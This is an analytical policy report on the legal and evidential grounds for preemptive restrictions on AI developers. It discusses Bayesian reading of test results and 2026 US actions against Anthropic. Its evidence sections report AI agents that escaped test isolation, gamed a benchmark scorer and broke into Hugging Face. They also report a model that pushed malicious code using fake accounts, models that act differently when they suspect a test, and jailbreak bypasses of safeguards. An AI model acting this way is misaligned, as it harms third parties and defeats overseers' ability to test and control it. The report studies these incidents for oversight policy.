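A rule that ignores risks below some minimum probability would not remove the worry about AI. Many researchers who fear extinction from AI put the chance at several per cent or more, so their argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. The dispute is about whether those estimates are credible and which restrictions would reduce the danger.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a tradition of acting before the science is settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They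 called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The Rio version is hard to object to but gives little guidance. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, but because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, regulators must still compare costs and benefits. The Wingspread version is too strict. Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks. Suspending the hospital model, for example, might protect some hospitals from attackers but deprive others of a tool their security staff use. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice vivid dangers, ignore how unlikely they are, and overlook the wider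 effects of preventing them.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, still supports special measures against worst cases, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when discounted for its low probability. Politicians put off measures that impose costs now but bring benefits much later. And the probabilities are sometimes unknown.

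In that last situation, one possible rule is maximin, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot, and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Following Rawls, Gardiner defends the rule only when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains given up.

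AI often fails the third condition. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. By these tests, a two-week hold on a doubtful release is easier to justify than a permanent ban, even if nobody can estimate *p*. Earlier uses of maximin also give reason for caution. Gardiner applied the rule to genetically modified crops and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

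Some AI researchers still want the Wingspread burden of proof. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of frontier models should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They think this can work even when people disagree about how capable AI will become, because it is easier to show that a weak model is safe. But they also say that current tests can reveal dangerous capabilities without reliably ruling them out. If so, a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban on strong models, depending on how the government defines "acceptable".

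### Preventive justice

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examine measures ranging from orders against terrorism suspects to quarantine. They accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but argue that it also owes each person a presumption of harmlessness. To detain someone as dangerous, they argue, the state should have to prove a serious danger, use the least restrictive measure that will work, and submit to regular review by a court.

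Suppose 100 people each have a 2 per cent chance of killing someone next year. If a life is valued at $10 million, locking them all up for the year saves $20 million on average. Under the formula, this is justified as long as a year of each person's freedom is worth less than $200,000. Ashworth and Zedner would object that about 98 of the prisoners would have hurt nobody, and that the state has treated all 100 as hazards rather than as people who can choose to obey the law.

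This objection is much weaker for an AI model, which is not a person and cannot be imprisoned. Drug regulators already presume that a new medicine is unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. But the objection still has some force for the people behind the model, especially if an order bars them from their profession. By analogy, a regulator could stop presuming a model harmless after a bad test, but keep presuming the company harmless until there is evidence about how the company behaves.

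Restricting a careful developer with a dangerous model is probably more like quarantine than detention. The state confines a traveller because they carry an infectious disease, without implying that they did anything wrong, and it should lift the order when the danger ends.

### The last chance to act

The law of war has dealt with early action the longest. It distinguishes pre-emption, which means striking first against an imminent attack, from prevention, which means striking at a more distant threat. What this report calls a preemptive restriction on an AI actor could be of either kind. Deen Chatterjee, in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, explains that the bar for prevention is much higher because governments are more likely to misjudge a distant danger, and because baseless fear or false pretences could start many wars.

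The standard test for acting early comes from a raid in December 1837. American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels in British Canada. A British-led party crossed the border, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people. In the diplomatic exchange that followed, the US government insisted that a state acting this way must show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

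Read literally, that test would rule out almost any restriction on an AI developer, because a regulator with time to commission an evaluation also has time to deliberate. Modern governments read it more loosely. The UK Attorney General's *The modern law of self-defence* (2017), a speech by Jeremy Wright, adopts a list of factors written by Daniel Bethlehem, a former government lawyer. They include how soon an attack may come, how probable and how large it is, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less collateral damage. The list contains much of the formula but does not multiply the factors together. Wright added that a government need not know exactly where or how the attack will come, but he rejected the use of armed force to stop a threat from materialising in the first place.

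Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* objects that this approach erodes the legal limits, because a threat has to be immediate, specific and identifiable. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* makes the more precise criticism that Wright quoted the *Caroline* phrase as a description of the attack, when it describes the need for defence. He therefore conflated two meanings of imminence, that the attack is about to happen and that the last opportunity to prevent it is about to close.

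The last chance to stop an attack may come months or only minutes before it begins. A state may be able to strike an armed group while it is assembled abroad, but not once its members have crossed the border and scattered, even if their attacks are months away. Publishing a model's weights is very similar, because the developer can't recall them afterward. If an attack is hours away but a drone overhead can still stop it minutes before it begins, the last-chance reading requires the government to wait longer than a test of imminence would. A developer that hosts its own model and can switch it off at once may be in the same position, provided somebody would notice the attack starting.

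The last-chance reading therefore suits AI better, but it is easier to abuse because it is hard to disprove a claim that now is the last chance to act. A regulator who relies on this reading should have to name the event that would end that chance, such as a scheduled release.

In *Preventive War* (2016, first published in 2004), David Luban judges general rules, rather than individual wars, by their consequences. He argues that a general permission for preventive war would produce too many wars, even if some of them were worth fighting. He defends a narrower permission for preventive war against serious threats from rogue states. It excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts.

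Luban's method applies to AI better than his exclusion of unintended threats does. A regulator should ask what would happen if every official with similar evidence acted the same way, which is another reason to count the harm from future misuse. But excluding unintended threats would leave out theft and accidents, which are among the main reasons for restricting AI. The exclusion makes sense for war, which kills innocent people. Suspending a model seldom does that, so a government can act on a danger that nobody intended.

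### A closing window, or a reason to wait

Barnett applies the last-chance argument to the whole project of restraining AI. In the formula, waiting raises *C*, because businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on AI, and developers gain more money to lobby with. It also lowers *r*, because chips spread to more places and training becomes cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slower rate and under 3 × 10²² at the faster one. A legal limit set at today's level would no longer cover that model. By the time a government is sure of *p*, the threshold for acting may have risen above it.

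Under Barnett's classification, a government can recover from some of these losses, which are company influence, other states' refusal to allow inspections, and weak enforcement. The spread of chips is difficult to reverse, and better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The less burdensome steps Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips and monitoring capabilities, mostly protect against the recoverable losses and the spread of chips, or give warning of better algorithms and dangerous models. Slowing algorithmic progress would mean restricting research, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers about their work, which would be burdensome and hard to reconcile with free speech.

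Even the less burdensome restrictions have drawbacks. Barnett suggests chips that work only while reporting their location, and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. The sales limits would strengthen those companies, and a government might keep the tracking system long after the danger had passed.

The case for waiting starts from the same ignorance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They advise governments to avoid costly measures that make sense only if a particular estimate is right. US guidance in force until 2023, which Sunstein quotes, similarly told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they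 lacked data, though it warned that delay also has disadvantages. Waiting also lets a government write rules for the dangers that turn out to be real.

These are good reasons to avoid burdensome restrictions, but weaker reasons to avoid monitoring. Waiting makes sense when the evidence is likely to arrive before the last chance to act. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, so a small first attack might give enough warning to prevent a large one. But a developer can't withdraw published weights or a model that has escaped its control.

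Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise in which strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. They believe that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Legislators could commit now to restrictions that would apply only once there was evidence of those capabilities, but they would have to name the capabilities in advance and have tests that can detect them.

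## What evidence can show that an AI developer or system is dangerous?

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability without showing that the model will do harm. In the hospital case, three conditions must hold for the model to force a hospital to close. The model must be able to break into hospital networks as hospitals actually run them. An attacker must get it to do so despite the developer's safeguards, or the model must do it unasked. And the attack must get past the people defending the network. A regulator can have plenty of evidence about the model's abilities and almost none about the other two conditions.

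### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of new models are truly dangerous, meaning that they could do the damage under real conditions. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 116 flagged models, of which only 18 are dangerous, or about 15.5 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

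*P(dangerous | positive) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155*

The figure is low because there are 49 harmless models for every dangerous one, so a modest error rate among the harmless models produces more false alarms than there are dangerous models.

If a second test, just as accurate and independent of the first, is also positive, the probability of danger rises to about 62 per cent. This is because the second test flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 harmless ones. Each positive result multiplies the odds of danger by nine, because a dangerous model is nine times as likely as a harmless one to test positive. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it is a useful way to grade any evidence. If dangerous and harmless models produce a piece of evidence equally often, the ratio is one and the regulator learns nothing from it.

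Two tests are independent if the second is no more likely than usual to repeat the first one's mistakes. Real tests are rarely independent. Two evaluators may use the same public hacking challenges, or both may leave out defences that a real network would have. If the second test wrongly flags half of the 98 harmless models instead of a tenth, a model that tests positive twice has only a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous.

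| Test results | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None yet | 2% |
| One positive | 15.5% |
| Two positives, independent | 62% |
| Two positives, where the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 25% |
| One negative | 0.2% |

Incidents that share a cause are not separate proofs of danger. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The same outside partner built all four tests, and in each one a configuration mistake connected the model to the internet after the testers had told it that it was in a simulation.

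### The December test

Some of the strongest capability evidence of 2026 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

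UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a cyber range with stronger security than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find. The institute spent five months on the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a small criminal group could afford to run either model this way.

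The older model's failure makes the result much more informative, because if every model had succeeded, the range could not have distinguished dangerous models from the rest. The 12 successes provide less evidence than 12 independent tests would, because they all took place on one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error on that network gave the model a head start. The successes show that the model can reliably hack that network, but they are weaker evidence that it can hack networks built differently.

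Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to an independent check. It reports results on the security company's own challenges, some of which use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A second evaluator using different tasks therefore also found a large improvement, as well as a limit that the British range was not hard enough to reveal.

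AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with that rating. Once the developer and the government's testers agree that a model has this capability, the argument for keeping it on sale has to depend on safeguards and on how well defenders can protect real networks.

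### From a test to harm in use

In the December test, UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and it says the results do not reflect public use. No security team was watching the network either. AISI had already noted that its earlier test networks lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert, unlike a well-defended network. A model that faces no penalty for alerts can try things that would get it removed from a hospital's network within minutes.

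Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of getting past a dangerous model's safeguards, and that the attack then has a 50 per cent chance of beating the defenders. Before any test, the model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the probability of harm is 2 per cent × 40 per cent × 50 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. One positive test raises it to 3.1 per cent, and two independent ones raise it to 12.5 per cent. In the earlier example of a $100 billion attack, a 14-day hold that averted half the harm was justified if the probability of harm was at least 0.56 per cent, and a 180-day halt if it was at least 7.2 per cent. One positive test is therefore enough for the hold but not for the halt. Two independent positive tests justify the halt, but if the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is only 5 per cent and the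 halt is not justified.

A test with the safeguards off is close to the right one when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, or when someone might steal them, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. For a model that the developer hosts, the regulator needs separate evidence about how well the safeguards work.

The existence of a bypass, often called a jailbreak, doesn't help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, because every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's summary of the institute's first trends report. Officials still find a bypass persuasive because anyone can watch it work. The details can be informative, so a regulator should want to know how long the bypass took to find, how much it unlocks, and whether the unlocked model can do anything that freely available models can't. The time AISI's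 testers needed to find a universal bypass, which gets round a model's rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about much the same points in June 2026, over a bypass of the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model.

### When models misbehave

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. If a model misbehaves when nobody asked it to, that is evidence that it could cause harm without a hostile user.

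In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) were supposed to work in isolation on a benchmark called ExploitGym, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation, within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, and they then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

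Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the benchmark. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which OpenAI commissioned, found instead that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Perez adds that later reports contradicted the first public account, of a single system straying in pursuit of its goal.

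A regulator acting in the first week would not have known whose agents they were, and even in the second week it would have been wrong about how many took part and why. But the intrusion was never in doubt, and that would have been enough to justify ordering the company to cut its test agents off from the internet, which makes sense regardless of why the agents intruded. The intrusion would have been a poor basis for predicting what the models would do elsewhere.

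Three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Yet some of the most damaging facts fall outside that week and come from OpenAI's own report. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but an outside inquiry should not depend on the company choosing to disclose such facts.

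OpenAI also reports that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the incident is weak evidence that customers' agents would do the same. It is stronger evidence against the developer, which had monitoring that would have worked but was not using it where it ran its riskiest tests. Suspending public access would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were working inside the company. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need to restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

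Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident that month, in which UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

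Nine of 43 runs is about a fifth, which is too many to dismiss as a fluke. But that rate comes from one unusual setup, in which the model was told to hack something and had an open connection and no safeguards. The best way to tell whether the model typically behaves this way is to rerun the scenario, changing one feature at a time, which the Cologne court could not do with the AfD.

### The developer's record, insiders and stated intent

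How a company handled past dangers is some of the best evidence of how it will handle future ones, but a simple count of incidents can mislead. Anthropic found the first three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A developer that searches this widely will report more incidents than one that barely searches, so a regulator that punishes high counts will discourage companies from searching. Better evidence is how quickly a company acted on early warnings and whether it found the problem before its victims did. By those measures, the Hugging Face incident counts heavily against OpenAI.

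Employees often know about ignored warnings that no outside test could reveal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear legal protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, because developers disclose so little about matters such as security and pre-release testing. But an insider may have seen only part of a project, or may resent the company. An accusation can't be rerun like a test, but a regulator can use it to decide which documents to request. A specific and plausible account should be enough to justify demanding those documents, though seldom enough to justify suspending a model.

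Stated intent is important in the party cases, but it is the weakest evidence here, because careless developers say they want safe models as readily as careful ones do. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but OpenAI's agents had still broken into his company. A developer's plans are more useful evidence than its stated values, since a regulator can learn from an announced release date when its last chance to act will come. Admissions against a company's own interest also deserve weight. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and a company has little commercial reason to say that if it isn't true.

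### Models that suspect a test

All of this evidence depends on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

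One difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, meaning that the suspicion had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the company said almost nothing about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse.

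When models can recognise tests, mainly the reassuring results become less reliable. A model cannot fake a break-in, so a success on a range like Zero Energy is equally strong evidence of the capability whether or not the model suspected a test. A model that fails may be unable to break in, or it may not have tried. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The catch rate falls from 90 to 45 per cent, and the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

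A model can also behave worse when it doubts that its surroundings are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, which weakens any argument that it would have spared people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

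Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness of being tested explains the difference. If two well-informed investigators with access to the model can't agree on the cause, a regulator with a week to decide should not treat good behaviour in a test as proof of safety.

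### Evidence in the company's hands

Most of the relevant data belongs to the developer. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on unusually deep access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details might increase the danger under study. But readers then have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, much of which METR admits was open to several interpretations.

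METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The terms were different for a lighter review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Still, a review that the subject can veto is weaker evidence in the subject's favour, because the public might never see an unfavourable one.

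METR thinks an independent investigator needs to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Developers currently grant such access voluntarily. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which an order to stop would be based. A regulator could see trade secrets without publishing them, though using secret evidence in court raises a separate fairness problem. Without a right of this kind, a government that has to prove danger must rely largely on what the accused company chooses to hand over.

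### Who has to prove what

After one positive test, the hospital model has a 15.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. The government cannot show that the model is probably dangerous, and the developer cannot show that it is safe, so the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

Those who would put the burden of proof on developers usually want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the hospital model, the main claim might be that public access will not lead to a successful attack on a hospital. The developer could support it by showing that the model lacks the skill, that safeguards stop people from using the skill, or that monitoring would catch an attack in time to cut the user off. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part of the argument. The December results make it hard to argue that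 the Astra models lack hacking skill, so a safety case for them has to rely largely on safeguards and monitoring. It is harder to show that these are adequate, because AISI's testers found a bypass in every system they tried and agents are becoming harder to monitor.

The best reason to make the developer prove safety is that the developer has the data. If the government must prove danger instead, a company gains by running fewer tests and sharing less. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a strong reason to fill gaps in the evidence, because those gaps count against it. OpenAI applied a version of this rule to itself when it stepped up its security and safeguard testing because it could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical level.

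There are strong objections to requiring safety cases. Nobody can prove that no bypass exists, so a demanding official could reject any safety case by asking for one more test, without having to say what the company had done wrong. The Turkish and Thai party cases make this a realistic worry. Writing a safety case also takes staff that a small developer may not have. And a long document can look rigorous while relying on tests that the model recognised as tests.

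Shifting the burden of proof only above a capability threshold partly answers this objection. Most models are harmless, so asking every developer to prove it would be expensive and uncover little danger. Dangerous models are more common above a well-chosen threshold, so a model that tests positive there is more likely to be dangerous. If 20 per cent of models above the threshold are dangerous, a positive result from the test in the worked example means a 69 per cent chance of danger, compared with 15.5 per cent across all models. A model with a clean result still has a 2.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. It is therefore reasonable to ask developers of models above the threshold, but not all developers, for more than a clean test.

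The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, calls regulatory thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what a threshold is for before choosing a measure, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users. Because the technology moves quickly, they think the law should let officials replace the measure itself, not just adjust the number. The report also accepts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. Any restriction imposed before harm occurs needs evidence of this kind. But the thresholds it discusses trigger duties to disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report accidents. The report does not argue for or against any particular law, so it does not directly support keeping a model above a threshold off the market until its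 developer proves it safe.

A capability threshold is a better indicator of danger than computing power, but someone has to decide when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If crossing a threshold shifts the burden of proof to the developer, a developer that evaluates its own models can keep the burden on the government by interpreting its results too favorably. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, using tests that the company can repeat and dispute.

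## What happened when the US government restricted AI companies in 2026?

The US government tried to restrict frontier AI developers at least four times in 2026. Two of these attempts were binding measures against Anthropic. The other two were requests that no statute required anyone to follow, one to OpenAI about a new model and one to several developers about codebreaking research. The government published very little evidence for any of the four, so most of what the public knows comes from the companies, court files and reporters' unnamed sources.

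### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, used classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen each exchange) to send requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Perez, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government.

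People started attacking Fable's safeguards immediately. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a different bypass. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials then learned of the researchers' report.

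Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

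The department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the department's decision to these commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are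 back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

Only the classifier addressed the bypass. Anthropic says the other commitments combined existing work with its own new proposals, and they may well be good policy. But a company can't easily refuse such commitments while its main product is switched off, and an official who can get them this way has a reason to issue the next order on weak evidence.

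### Two accounts of the same bypass

Perez points out that the government has never published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI from earlier that month could not have supplied one, because it does not specify who may halt a deployment and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The nearest thing to an official explanation is a letter of 26 June from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic would work with the government on standards for security assessments. Lutnick thus explained why the department was relenting, but not what the danger had been.

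In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported that three weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested (at least eight) could write the same exploit code.

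If that is right, the demonstration provided almost no evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be a significant admission from the department that issued the order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. Outsiders have established only that the bypass was real, since Amazon's researchers found it, and that the order had the dates and effects reported, which nobody disputes.

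Officials made no detailed public argument for the directive, but one can be made. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Within days, someone had bypassed part of those safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects researchers to eventually find a universal bypass. An official who heard about the first bypass might reasonably want the model offline while testers looked for a more serious one, especially since the developer could restore a hosted model quickly.

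This is a decent case for a short hold on Fable 5, but it doesn't fit the order well. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal, whom the directive did not restrict. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a less restricted model and didn't need a bypass. If the worry was that foreign governments would gain Mythos-level skills, a nationality rule makes more sense, but then the Amazon report is barely relevant. Anthropic's decision to cut everyone off made the order more effective against the bypass than the government had apparently planned, and much more disruptive.

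In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. A developer that can sort its users by nationality could obey a similar order without shutting down, but it would have to collect identity data on everyone who uses its models.

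### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

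On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In a post the next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company doing business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic, calling the decision final.

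The formal findings followed on 3 March under two procurement laws. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one earlier public use of either law. The reasons came from a four-page memorandum in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed its limits had been crossed.

The designation was a preemptive restriction because it relied on this forecast to shut Anthropic out of other contractors' defence work over sabotage the company might commit. Merely ceasing to buy Anthropic's product would have been a choice of supplier, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. It sued on 9 March in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal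 appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling

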